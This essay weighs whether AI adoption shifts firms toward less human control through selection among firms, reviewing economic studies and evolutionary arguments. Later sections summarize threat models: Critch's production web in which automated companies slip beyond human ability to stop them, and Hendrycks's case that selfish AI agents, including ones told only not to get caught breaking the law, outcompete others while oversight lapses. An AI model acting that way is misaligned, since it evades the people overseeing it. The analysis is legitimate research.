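Large firms lead in adopting AI, but some evidence suggests that small firms change more after adopting it. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) followed Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 and compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at these firms was 11% below trend, relative to firms that had not adopted AI. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. These firms hired fewer people rather than dismissing anyone, and the shortfall was 25% in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7% in the others.

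Small established firms can change the make-up of their workforce within about two years, without the confrontation of layoffs. It is less clear whether they changed who makes decisions. A firm that was already heading for trouble might also have hired less. The larger Danish adopters showed no such gap. In the United States, finance chiefs at large companies expect AI to reduce their workforces, while those at smaller firms expect modest growth. The pattern may therefore differ between countries, or it may reverse as large companies get further in adopting AI.

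AI has made it easier for almost any firm to start changing, because a subscription costs little and disrupts nobody. Large companies have adopted it faster than one would expect if firms were generally slow to change. Rebuilding core work is harder, and seems to have been hardest for old manufacturers whose productivity depended on routines that AI disrupted. It seems to have been easier for young firms and for large companies with technical staff and several sites. There is little direct evidence yet that firms become more flexible after moving their work to software. The manufacturers that survived later grew, which is consistent with greater flexibility, but they could also have grown because the new systems were better.

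The first half of premise 1 therefore describes some established firms much better than others, and the large companies it describes worst produce a good part of the output.

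## Whether AI is changing which firms are founded, grow and fail

Premise 1 requires both that old firms change slowly and that the move to AI come through the founding, growth and failure of firms. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have learned a fair amount about how AI affects founding, less about growth, and very little about failure.

### More new firms, and smaller ones

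Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, followed 94,789 American startups that opened between 2018 and 2021 and had 11 workers on average. Because they couldn't see how much AI each startup used, they estimated its exposure, the share of its tasks that generative AI could do, from the jobs its staff held just before ChatGPT came out. They compared more and less exposed startups in the same industry, state and quarter.

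Four in five startups had an AI exposure between 0.25 and 0.50, where 1 means AI could do every task. Going from the bottom of that range to the top lowered employment by about 2% after the release. Extrapolating to a fully exposed startup gives a cut of about 8%. The cuts came from people leaving rather than from slower hiring, and they fell mostly on junior staff.

These startups already existed, so their cuts are adaptation. To study founding, Gupta and colleagues compared 8,665 markets, each a single industry in one state. After ChatGPT's release, the more exposed half gained about 6% more new startups per quarter, relative to the less exposed half. The total number of startups rose by only about 1%, since most startups in a market are not new. New startups added roughly as many jobs as older startups cut.

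The comparison between markets is weaker than the one between startups because it doesn't hold the industry constant. If investors rushed into software after 2022 because they were excited about AI, markets full of programmers would have gained startups even if AI had made nothing cheaper to build. But investment funds that specialized in exposed markets made about 8% more first investments, and each was about 12% smaller. This counts against the explanation, because excited investors would more likely have made bigger investments, while smaller ones make sense if starting a company now costs less.

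Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, found a larger effect, with 20% more startups in exposed industries than in less exposed ones. They measured exposure by what people asked Anthropic's Claude to do, and used broader records of new businesses. Startups in exposed industries opened with about 25% fewer employees, but there were enough of them that employment in new firms rose by 7%.

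In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) used official records of 12.8 million firms registered in China between 2021 and 2024. They divided the country into hexagons of about five square kilometres and identified the 6% where someone had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019, expecting people there to adopt generative AI sooner. After ChatGPT's release, these hexagons each gained about five more new firms per quarter than other hexagons in the same city. Across 10,183 hexagons and eight quarters, that is about 410,000 firms, or 6% of all firms registered in China in that period.

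Small firms account for the whole increase. The hexagons with AI patents gained about eight more small firms per quarter and lost about three large ones. "Small" means registered capital below one million yuan, or roughly $140,000, so the same business can count as large or small depending on how much capital its founder registers. Cai and colleagues found that repeat founders near AI patents tended to register less capital than they had for their previous firm. They think AI let these founders work on a smaller scale. But in July 2024 a new company law began requiring owners to pay in their registered capital within five years, which gave founders another reason to register less.

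Comparing hexagons within a city controls for events that affected the whole city equally, but not for events that affected business districts more than residential ones. China dropped its zero-Covid restrictions in December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, and business districts may have had more to recover. When Cai and colleagues repeated the analysis with patents unrelated to AI, which presumably also cluster in business districts, the effect largely disappeared, so the reopening is less likely to explain the whole increase.

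The 6% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. When Cai and colleagues capped extreme values across the whole sample, the estimate fell from 5.0 extra firms per hexagon to 2.5, which would make the national share about 3%. The calculation also assumes that ChatGPT had no effect on the number of firms founded in the other 94% of hexagons.

Many of the new businesses may never employ anyone. *Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher, 2026), a preliminary paper, tracks applications for the tax number that American employers need. Between October 2022 and March 2026, applications rose by 46% in professional services, which is highly exposed to AI, and by 7% in construction, which is not. Over the same period, applications from businesses that planned to pay wages fell by about 28% in a sector of average exposure. They fell less in more exposed sectors, but the fitted trend is negative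 even for finance, the most exposed. Gallacher can't rule out that other trends in these sectors explain the pattern.

A slight increase in the number of small firms does little by itself to change an economy. Suppose new startups produce 5% of an industry's output, and their level of human control is 0.3 below that of other firms. Their entry lowers the industry's average by 0.015. If AI then raises the startups' output by a twentieth, the average falls by less than another 0.001. How new firms work therefore matters far more than whether there are slightly more of them. A firm with few staff can still have a high level of human control, since the owner of a one-person company may make every decision in it.

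### Whether AI-native firms are a new organizational form

*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on how new AI firms are organized. It covers startups that went through Y Combinator, a program that funds and trains founders, between 2020 and 2024, and a wider group of American startups with venture capital. Compared with other startups of the same age and industry, AI-native firms were 25% smaller. Engineers made up a 13% larger share of their staff, while the shares of managers and of entry-level workers were each about 15% lower. They had half a level less hierarchy, and investors valued them about as highly as the other startups.

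The 25% comes from Y Combinator, and in the wider group the gap was only 12%, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* The article attributes the gap to building AI into the product, which predicted a smaller staff. Naming tools such as GitHub Copilot in job adverts didn't, although AI-native firms were 2.6 times as likely to do so. Antoine Buteau, who has summarized the paper, gives the example of Gamma, which makes presentation software. Gamma's customers describe the slides they want and revise them with the software, so about 30 employees can serve millions of users, whereas a design agency needs people for every order, even if they use AI to work faster.

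Organizational ecologists define an organizational form by a shared blueprint of goals, authority, technology and market. AI-native firms share a technology but not a market, since an AI-native tutoring company and an AI-native debt collector have different customers and competitors. Their authority structures differ from those of other startups only in degree, by half a level of hierarchy. In health care, media and other services, however, AI-native firms had only about 30% of the staff of comparable startups. AI-native firms that do the work of a staffed service business therefore look more like a distinct form than AI-native firms in general do.

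The AI label is also unreliable because Y Combinator companies choose their own tags, and some may call themselves AI companies to attract investors. RocketList (2026), a site that tracks startups, reports that 79% of the tagged companies in the 2024 groups carry an AI tag, up from 20% in 2021. A label this common can't distinguish one form of organization from another. Some of the older companies may also have added AI after ChatGPT came out, which would mean they adapted rather than started as AI-native firms.

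The model of density dependence suggests a better test, based on how these firms affect each other. If the number of AI-native accounting firms predicted their founding and death rates better than the total number of accounting firms did, ecologists would have good reason to treat them as a separate form. Kim and Koning did not set out to test this.

The results suggest that firms founded around AI are organized differently from firms that adapt to it. The existing startups that Gupta and colleagues studied responded to AI by cutting junior staff and keeping senior staff, so the share of staff at manager level or above rose. AI-native firms also have a larger share of senior staff, but fewer managers. The two studies classify jobs differently, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea of imprinting.

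Comparable valuations are weak evidence about survival. They reflect what investors expect companies to earn, so AI-native startups benefit only as long as those expectations last. Startups that couldn't raise money often have no recent valuation, so the comparison tends to omit those closest to failing. Funding can also postpone failure. AI-native startups raise about 20% more money per employee, according to Fortune (2026). If each employee cost the same, the money would last 20% longer, and these startups would at first survive longer even if their businesses were no better. In practice, engineers cost more than junior staff, and the companies also have to pay for computing.

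### Whether AI makes firms grow

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, studied 21,559 American firms by combining Ramp's payment records with workforce data that Revelio Labs compiles from online profiles. They counted a firm as an adopter if it spent at least $100 on AI in three consecutive months. They called the third of adopters that spent the most per employee heavy adopters and the rest light adopters.

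| | Never adopted | Light adopters | Heavy adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average staff | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Share of all staff in the sample | 67% | 31% | 1.8% |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | – | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Median staff growth in the year before | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Estimated effect on staff over two years | – | −0.6% (not significant) | +10.2% |

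Adopters were growing faster than other firms before they bought any AI, so a comparison with firms that never adopted would attribute some of that existing growth to AI. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared each adopter with firms that adopted later and eventually spent similar amounts on AI. For light adopters, the two groups had grown at nearly the same pace beforehand. For heavy adopters, the two groups differed significantly in three of the 11 earlier months the researchers checked.

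Even if the firms matched perfectly before adoption, something else could have changed at the same time. A third of adopters had venture capital, but only a tenth of the other firms did. A startup that closes a funding round may buy AI tools and start hiring in the same month, while the later adopters it is compared with may not have raised money yet. The growth would then come from the funding. The effect was also statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software and media.

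Two of the study's three authors work at Ramp, which sells cards and payment software to the firms studied. The authors advise young people choosing between similar employers to pick the one that uses AI, which goes further than a correlation in one sector can support. But payment records are better evidence of AI use than survey answers, and the authors report results that weaken their case.

Large companies show a different pattern. *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) counts a listed company as an AI adopter if it has described its own use of AI to investors in two consecutive quarters. The paper matches 1,296 adopters from around the world with similar companies that had never adopted AI. After adoption, staff and revenue both grew about one percentage point a year more slowly than at the matched companies. Since ChatGPT's release, the revenue gap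 has closed, but staff growth is still 0.7 points slower. Managers' statements to investors are an imperfect measure of what a company does, and managers who already plan to cut staff may talk about AI more.

These results could both be right. Heavy adopters in the Ramp study have 27 employees on average, and among American manufacturers too, young firms gained from AI while older ones lost. But both studies partly measure growth by headcount. A test of selection should use growth in output instead, because firms that use AI can sell more while employing fewer people. Among the startups that Gupta and colleagues studied, full exposure lowered employment but raised the chance of being in the top fifth for sales by about a quarter. In the Census survey, Bonney and colleagues similarly found that firms using AI more broadly performed better, while putting it into business functions went with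 falling employment.

The experiment by Kim, Kim and Koning is the only one of these studies that separates AI's effect from the choice to adopt it, because the researchers randomly chose which startups saw the case studies. Its revenue results are therefore good evidence that knowing how to use AI can make a startup grow, at least over a few months and mostly for the best startups.

Even taken at face value, the Ramp result implies very little selection so far. Heavy adopters employ 1.8% of the staff in the sample. An extra 10% growth over two years would raise that share to 2.0% if nothing else changed. At that rate, they would take several decades to reach 10%. They could get there much sooner if their growth advantage increased. The estimated advantage does rise over time, to about 32% after 18 months, but only early adopters have been observed for that long.

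Large firms are the most likely to use AI. In the Ramp sample, 14% of firms with fewer than ten workers had adopted it, compared with about 40% of those with more than 250, and the Census survey shows the same pattern. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of how firms use ChatGPT, suggests that gaps between firms could widen if larger ones adopt AI earlier and fit it into their work better. That would be selection in favour of established firms that adapted first, much as when national chains took over American retail.

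A small percentage drop in employment at a large firm can also eliminate more jobs than a large percentage drop at a startup. Gupta and colleagues repeated their analysis on 464,877 American firms of all ages. Full exposure lowered employment by about 12% in firms up to five years old, and by about 3% in firms that were at least 25 years old and had more than 1,000 staff. At full exposure, an old company with 10,000 employees would lose about 300 jobs, as many as about 230 young firms with 11 employees each would lose in total.

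### What is known about failure

None of these studies compares closure rates between firms that use more AI and firms that use less. Kharazian and colleagues include a firm only in months when it is active, so a firm that closes drops out of the data. Cai and colleagues count registrations, not closures. Gupta and colleagues have a record for every startup in every quarter, so a startup that closed may appear as one with no staff. If so, closures could account for some of the 8% fall in employment, but they don't report closures separately from reductions at surviving startups.

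This gap could reverse the results on growth. Imagine 100 heavy adopters and 100 similar firms that haven't adopted yet, all starting at the same size. If the surviving heavy adopters grow 10% more than the other survivors, but nine more heavy adopters close, both groups end up with about the same number of staff. An analyst who saw only the survivors would conclude that the heavy adopters had grown more as a group.

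Public counts of failed startups don't show whether using AI affects survival. RocketList reports that 17.6% of the companies in Y Combinator's 2021 groups had stopped operating by September 2026, but doesn't separate them by AI use. Separating them by their current tags would be misleading, because a company that closed in 2022 couldn't have added an AI tag in 2023. Companies with the tag would therefore appear more likely to survive even if AI made no difference. The *AI Startup Survival Tracker* (2026), one programmer's project, classed 51 of 578 AI startups as "likely dead" in May 2026, based on public signs of activity. It put another 389 in an uncertain middle category and has no comparison group of startups without AI.

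The failures that matter most for premise 1 are those of established firms that lost their customers to AI-native ones. A translation agency might close because an AI-native rival undercut it, because its clients started using AI themselves, or because its owner retired. One firm displaced another only in the first case, and a bankruptcy record wouldn't distinguish it from the other two.

### The verdict on premise 1

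Nobody has shown that organizational change is moving from adaptation within firms to selection among them. AI has probably increased the number of new firms, and many of these are organized differently from older ones. Some of the firms that use AI most are growing quickly, though it is unclear how much of their growth is due to AI. But new firms produce a small share of output, and large established firms have adopted AI faster than most others. So most AI adoption up to early 2026 has almost certainly happened inside existing firms.

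This counts against premise 1 but doesn't refute it. Most AI use inside existing firms is shallow, and the premise is about who makes decisions, which none of these studies measured. Their data end between late 2024 and early 2026, and studies of such short periods tend to understate turnover.

To show a shift, researchers would need to follow the same industries for about ten years, including every firm that opened or closed. They would need each firm's output, its owner and a measure of human control rather than AI use, such as the share of loan refusals or dismissals that a person decided or could have reversed. They could then divide the change in average control into adaptation, growth, entry and exit, and check whether growth, entry and exit account for a rising share of it.

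Researchers could answer some of these questions with data that already exist or are easy to collect. The Census Bureau already asks firms about AI, and economists have long used its records to track which plants open and close, so linking the two would show whether firms that use AI fail more or less often than similar firms that don't. The Chinese registry that Cai and colleagues used also records whether each firm is still operating. Kim, Kim and Koning could check how many of their 515 startups are still open in a few years. Because their experiment was randomized, comparing closures between the two groups would give unusually good evidence of whether learning to reorganize around AI helps a firm survive.

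## Whether selection among firms can accumulate

Even if turnover came to account for most of the move to AI, Premise 2 would still require this selection to be strong and to push in the same direction long enough for its effects to accumulate. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the market does select among companies, since incompetent ones go bust, but that this selection has little cumulative effect and companies do not evolve.

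### What cumulative selection needs

Yudkowsky was answering the claim that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics. That may be true, but it leaves open how much pressure there is. Starting from the Price equation, Yudkowsky lists what selection needs before it can build anything complex:

1. Entities make copies of themselves.
2. They differ substantially in their characteristics.
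3. They differ substantially in how much they reproduce.
4. The link between characteristics and reproduction persists.
5. Offspring inherit the characteristics faithfully over many generations.
6. Births often replace a significant fraction of the population.
7. All of this continues through many rounds.

Of the requirements for cumulative selection, companies meet inheritance least well. Much of a company's character comes from its top officers, and a chief executive can't be copied. DNA is copied with only about one error per hundred million letters in each generation, so a gene with a 3% advantage can persist for the 768 generations it needs to spread, and another gene that depends on it can then arise. If a company's descendants hardly resemble it after four generations, selection that happened earlier than that has almost no lasting effect.

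A simple model shows how much inheritance matters. Suppose selection lowers average human control by 0.05 in each generation of firms. New firms then keep only a fraction h of the total fall so far, because their founders partly return to what they would have done anyway. The fall levels off at:

0.05 × h / (1 − h)

If h is 0.5, average control falls by at most 0.05, however long selection continues. If h is 0.9, it falls by 0.45, for example from 0.78 to 0.33. If h is above about 0.94, it falls to zero.

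The writer Gwern Branwen reached a similar view in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), starting from the puzzle that companies differ widely and persistently in efficiency, yet the best ones don't clone themselves and take over one industry after another. A bacterium that divides leaves a copy that is hard to tell from the original, but a corporation that spins off a division may create a firm with none of the qualities that made the parent successful.

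### How little a bankruptcy tells anyone

Gwern imagines a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Its managers make millions or billions of decisions over the years and then learn one bit of information, a yes or a no. They can't tell whether the firm failed because it hired the wrong accountant, chose the wrong city or had bad luck.

If a fraction f of firms survives, selection through failure adds at most −log₂ f bits of information across the whole population. When 10% of firms fail each year, that limit is 0.15 bits a year, or about 1.5 bits a decade. At that rate, it would take about 2,000 years to select a way of organizing a company that takes 300 independent yes-or-no choices to specify.

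Real companies contain arrangements at least that complicated, because people designed them. Yudkowsky compares a new business design to a mutation that already contains a thousand bits of human intelligence. Selection through bankruptcy then adds a few more bits. On this argument, if future firms run smoothly with almost nobody in charge, it will be because people worked out how to build them.

### What firms pass on

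One reply is that companies don't need offspring because their routines can be copied instead. *An evolutionary theory of economic change* (Nelson and Winter, 1982) treats the routine as its basic unit. Routines hold a firm's abilities, largely as tacit (unwritten) knowledge, so they persist but are hard to copy perfectly. When a routine performs badly, the firm searches for a better one, and this search plays the role of mutation. A bakery's way of ordering flour can therefore spread through an industry even if no bakery founds another.

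Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Firm as an Interactor*, ask whether routines replicate. For replication, they require that the original help cause the copy, that the two be similar, that the information that makes them similar come from the original, and that one thing become two. Routines meet these conditions. Employees carry them to new jobs, consultants carry them between clients, and a firm that builds a second plant may recreate the team from the first. But routines don't last as long as genes and are copied less accurately. Organizations may also be worse at imitation than individuals, whose ability to imitate evolved over millions of years. When one firm buys another, the acquired firm's routines seldom survive intact.

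This addresses the lack of offspring but not the lack of fidelity. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post also pointed out that companies can copy a good idea without reproducing. Another replied that very few companies had adopted statistical quality control, despite efforts from the 1930s to the 1980s to bring it into American manufacturing.

A blog post, *Are Routines Necessary for an Evolutionary Theory of the Firm?* (2006), argues that economists don't need a counterpart to genes, only firms that adjust slowly. If a hotel keeps its booking staff for ten years because the manager dislikes change, its customers have ten years to reward or punish it. This allows selection among existing hotels but doesn't explain how hotels founded later would resemble the winners, so the argument supports one round of selection better than many.

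Even persistent routines don't guarantee that the best firms survive. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists could treat firms as if they maximized profit, because something like natural selection would eliminate firms that didn't. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls checking this in his dissertation with simple models of an evolving industry and finding that the result depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned. The claim by Kulveit and colleagues that resisters "will eventually be displaced" has the same form as Friedman's and also needs assumptions, for instance that the winners expand and that the market keeps rewarding the same traits.

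### When one round is enough

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post accepted that the conditions may be necessary for building complex structures, but noted that selection can do a lot of damage without building any. For example, tiny robots might copy themselves until a separate circuit shuts the copying off. If one robot's offspring lack a working circuit, they could multiply exponentially. This takes a single step of selection, and the only change is that a part has stopped working.

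Disempowerment may depend less on cumulative selection than the evolution of an eye did. Reduced human control is a simple trait that a firm can acquire by no longer requiring a manager's signature on a form, and some firms already have it. Engineers, rather than selection among firms, supply the complicated part, which is an AI system good enough to make the decision.

In the earlier example of 100 firms, 20 already had little human control. For those 20 to become the whole population, selection has to supply log₂(100/20), or 2.3 bits. This would take about 15 years if 10% of the remaining firms failed every year, only high-control firms failed, and no new firms opened.

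Real failures have many causes, so differences in growth are a more realistic guide. Suppose low-control firms start with 20% of output and grow faster than the others by a constant factor:

| Growth advantage per year | Years until they produce 90% of output |
|---|---|
| 3% | 121 |
| 10% | 38 |
| 30% | 14 |

Existing firms could account for all of this growth, so faithful inheritance between generations of firms hardly matters here. How long an advantage persists matters much more, because a 10% advantage that reverses every few years would not accumulate.

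The trait is also more likely to spread because it is already fairly common. Yudkowsky cites a rule from biology that a new mutation with a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the whole population, because it usually dies out by chance while it is rare. If the rule held for firms, and 100 firms in a large population had the trait independently, the chance of all 100 lines dying out would be 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2%.

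A single round of selection can't reduce average human control below the level in the existing firms where people have the least control. The result also isn't permanent in the way that the runaway robots are, because anyone can still found a firm in which people make the decisions, unless such firms keep losing in the market or people forget how to run them.

So premise 2 is implausible if it means that firms evolve ever better ways of doing without people. The weaker claim, that selection could spread an existing trait within a few decades, is plausible if the trait's advantage is large and doesn't reverse.

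### Firms that can copy themselves

Gwern blames the poor fidelity of companies on their being "made of people". Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, considers companies whose workers and managers are all AI systems that can do basically anything a person can. Such a company could copy its best engineer thousands of times, with the engineer's judgment and tacit knowledge intact. It could also copy a whole team that works well together, or use the team as a template for a new company. Patel is only about 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms would work.

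A limited version already exists. Paperclip is open-source software for arranging AI agents into a company with an organization chart, goals and budgets. Paperclip's *Export & Import* explains that a user can save a company as a folder of text files and load it under a new name. The folder holds the agents' roles, instructions, skills and reporting lines. It names the type of AI system each agent connects to but doesn't contain the system, and it leaves out passwords and access keys. Copying the folder also doesn't transfer customers, contracts or reputation. eWeek's *Meet Paperclip* reports that the project collected 14,200 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in its first week, and that a marketplace for ready-made companies, such as content agencies and trading desks, was coming. Stars measure curiosity and don't show whether any of these companies earn money.

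Copying of this kind doesn't by itself remove people. Imported agents start with their schedules switched off so that someone can check them and set budgets first. Paperclip's *Businesses run by agents, governed by humans* describes the company as run partly by its own agents, with people setting the direction and approving what goes out.

Going through Yudkowsky's conditions, AI has so far changed some of them a little and others hardly at all:

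| Condition | Effect of AI now | Effect of full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Makes the set-up of agent-run companies copyable | Makes the whole workforce copyable |
| Differences in traits | Adds AI-native firms, but gives many firms the same models | Could shrink if a few templates spread everywhere |
| Differences in growth | May widen them, but the evidence is thin | Would widen them, as firms could buy computing power instead of hiring |
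| Lasting link between the two | Probably weakens it, as new models change which ways of working pay | Unclear |
| Faithful inheritance | Improves it for written procedures | Extends it to skills and tacit knowledge |
| Frequent births | Raises them slightly | Could raise them a lot |
| Many rounds | Leaves this mostly alone | Could shorten each round, but not to the speed of software |

The last row limits the others. A firm can copy a team of agents in minutes, but customers may take months to notice that the service has got worse, and a lender may not learn for years whether a borrower can repay a loan. Patel also expects the market to remain the slow outer test of a firm's plans.

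Hodgson and Knudsen treat the firm as the unit that markets select because its routines normally disappear when it fails. But if a firm's routines are instructions in a public repository, someone else could load them the day after it closes. Bankruptcy would then no longer remove a bad way of working, or a good one whose firm was unlucky.

Firms would have reason to keep their most valuable routines secret instead. Patel expects that once labour is trivial to copy, a firm's main protection will be its data and intellectual property. Rivals then couldn't imitate a successful firm, and its methods would spread mainly through its own growth. More of the change would then come from selection and less from adaptation, as premise 1 says. If this went far enough, though, only a few giant firms would remain, and the market can't select much among so few. *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional scenario,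 describes this kind of concentration. Slow adopters fail in the late 2030s because they can't compete on price, and the companies with the most data on management start most of the new firms, until regulators break up the monopolies.

### Many firms, few models

If firms stop differing, selection stops. In Price's equation, the selection term depends on the variance of a trait, so halving the differences between firms cuts selection to a quarter. In the 100-firm example, selection lowered average control by 0.048 when the two groups were 0.6 apart. If the gap were 0.3 and control had the same effect on growth, the drop would be 0.012. Yudkowsky used this point to argue that nanodevices built as exact copies would barely evolve.

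Firms that rely on the same few AI models could become alike. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) studied code from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science contests. Developers' choices stayed diverse when they decided for themselves, but they ended up with the same defaults when they left the decision to the model. If firms behave like these developers, they will differ least in the decisions that people have handed over to AI, so selection among firms will weaken as human control falls.

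Shared advice could have the same effect on strategy. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) gave leading language models seven common business dilemmas. According to Levina's (2026) summary, across thousands of simulations the models chose the same fashionable strategies almost uniformly, whatever the company's situation. They favored standing out from competitors and using AI to assist workers rather than replace them. Managers who followed the advice about AI would keep more human control, but the next generation of models might recommend the opposite to all of them at once.

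Competition gives firms a reason to avoid becoming alike. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) gives the example of drug companies that all use one algorithm to rank promising compounds. Only one company can patent a given compound, so they wouldn't all pursue the top one. But this assumes that someone at each company considers what the others will do. In the coordination games of *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), human players diverged when the payoffs rewarded it, while language models kept making similar choices. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studies a freight market where language models act for the shippers. The models agreed to an extreme degree on the first day, but whether the agreement lasted depended on the market's institutions.

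Studies also disagree about whether AI reduces the variety of new ideas. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review, reports that AI gives each entrepreneur more ideas but makes different entrepreneurs' ideas more alike. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) found that programmers who use AI try more new combinations of software libraries, including combinations new to the whole field. None of this research measured how firms divide decisions between people and machines. Two firms with the same model can still divide them very differently because each has to learn where AI belongs in its own work, as *How Organizations Use AI* points out. For now, shared models probably reduce variety in how delegated work is done more than in how much firms delegate.

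### Whether selection moves to the models

If thousands of firms left most decisions to a few models, the differences that mattered for selection would be between the models. Harvard's D3 Institute counts roughly 1,600 firms that build AI applications, which rely on a much more concentrated set of suppliers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic held about 90% of the market for models sold to businesses at the end of 2025, according to UDLAP's Observatorio Global.

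Models meet some of Yudkowsky's conditions far better than firms do, since they can be copied perfectly and have many descendants. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a public repository. As developers adapted one model from another, licences became more permissive and multilingual models tended to become English-only. This is descent with modification, but not necessarily selection. Price's equation puts changes between parent and offspring in a separate term from selection, and these changes could simply reflect developers' preferences. Limited variety is also a problem. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that most of the site's models, by then over three million, descend from a few foundation models, and that populations of merged models stop improving as their members grow alike.

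Selection among the large commercial suppliers looks weak so far. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all still growing, but cautions that this might not last once the market matures. Even if customers abandoned two of the three suppliers, their choice would supply at most 1.6 bits of information, and nearly everything else about the surviving model would come from the people who built it.

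Suppose one of three suppliers changes a default so that its purchasing agent pays any invoice below $10,000 without asking. Overnight, 5,000 firms that never touched the setting stop making that decision themselves. No firm has grown, shrunk or closed, so the whole change counts as adaptation in the Price equation, although it was chosen by the supplier's product team and not by any manager at those firms. If customers then prefer the agent that interrupts them less, the other two suppliers will have to decide whether to copy the default, and competition will be acting on the three suppliers instead of the 5,000 firms.

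## Whether competition favours organizations with less human control

Strong selection among firms would reduce people's influence only if premise 3 holds, meaning that the winners tend to be firms in which people make fewer of the decisions. The arguments for this premise are mostly theoretical, and most of the experiments study AI agents rather than firms.

### The cost of keeping people in charge

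Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions than people about investments, supply chains and resource use. A company whose managers insist on checking those decisions then pays for the managers' time and acts more slowly, and it may fall too far behind to compete.

Besides better and faster decisions, "Gradual Disempowerment" gives three reasons why companies would move to AI. Companies can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, while a human expert needs years of training. Employers have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but owe almost nothing comparable for AI. And a firm that expects to automate a job has less reason to train anyone for it, which leaves it with fewer alternatives to AI later. These three are reasons to employ fewer people, and only the argument about better and faster decisions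 is directly about control.

Oversight that is cheap today could become a serious competitive disadvantage if AI makes other work cheaper. Suppose an accounting firm spends $88 on each set of accounts, including $5 for a partner to check them. A rival that skips the check spends 6% less, a difference few clients would notice. If AI then cuts every other cost by 90%, the first firm spends $13.30 and the rival $8.30, which is 38% less. The first firm could save money by checking only a sample of accounts, but people would then oversee fewer of its decisions.

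### Critch's production web

It may not matter who gives up control first. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up.

Critch's main example is a "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with each other. In one version, software replaces managers before engineers, and in another, engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the companies, which would otherwise have stopped using them. In every version people end up unable to stop the companies, and eventually die out as the companies use up land, water and air. The argument behind these stories is roughly:

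1. Companies that automate more of their decisions produce and negotiate faster.
2. Competition moves business towards faster companies, whichever jobs they automate first.
3. If one company, bank or country holds back, others take its place.

Critch concludes that people lose control of production even if some companies keep humans in control, so correcting or closing individual companies won't be enough to prevent this. He suggests also reducing the competitive pressure.

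Step 1 already contains most of premise 3, and Critch supports it with stories rather than data. Automation alone also doesn't establish the conclusion. If its AI systems did what its shareholders wanted, a fully automated company could keep pace with its rivals and still spend its profits as the shareholders wished. Shareholders who could redirect the company in practice would keep a good deal of control, even though they made few of its decisions.

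### Hendrycks on selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies selection to AI systems themselves:

1. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
2. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because AI systems differ, new versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread more than others.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that help them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "never break the law", so it should do better whenever breaking the law is advantageous. Hendrycks also describes how oversight could disappear without any agent seizing power. People check an AI system's work carefully at first, but after months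 or years without having to correct it, the company drops the checks to save money.

The conclusion follows partly from the definition, because Hendrycks says an AI system that takes over someone's job is often selfish in this sense. The rest depends on what users reward. In one of Hendrycks's examples, people left Internet Explorer for other web browsers because it was slow, unstable and insecure, so selection favoured products that served users better. But selection could favour harmful products if users can't tell a useful system from one that only appears useful, a possibility Hendrycks also raises.

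### Three traits that tend to go together

These arguments tend to conflate using more AI, employing fewer people and leaving fewer decisions to people, but an organization can do one without the others. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, opened a San Francisco shop called Andon Market. Its AI manager hired two full-time workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*), so the shop employs people who make few of its important decisions. A one-person company whose owner makes every decision is the opposite case.

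Most of the evidence on growth concerns AI use or staffing. Kharazian and colleagues measured spending on AI, and Bonin and colleagues measured employment, but neither study recorded who made the firms' decisions. McElheran and colleagues came closer to recording this. They found that AI reduced workers' role in running the older factories that lost productivity, which counts against premise 3, at least for the first years after adopting AI.

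Growth figures can even point the wrong way. In this made-up market, all 100 firms are the same size at the start:

| | People approve most decisions | People approve few decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use a lot of AI | 10 firms, growing 13% | 30 firms, growing 11% |
| Firms that use some AI | 50 firms, growing 4% | 10 firms, growing 2% |
| All firms | 60 firms, growing 5.5% | 40 firms, growing 8.75% |

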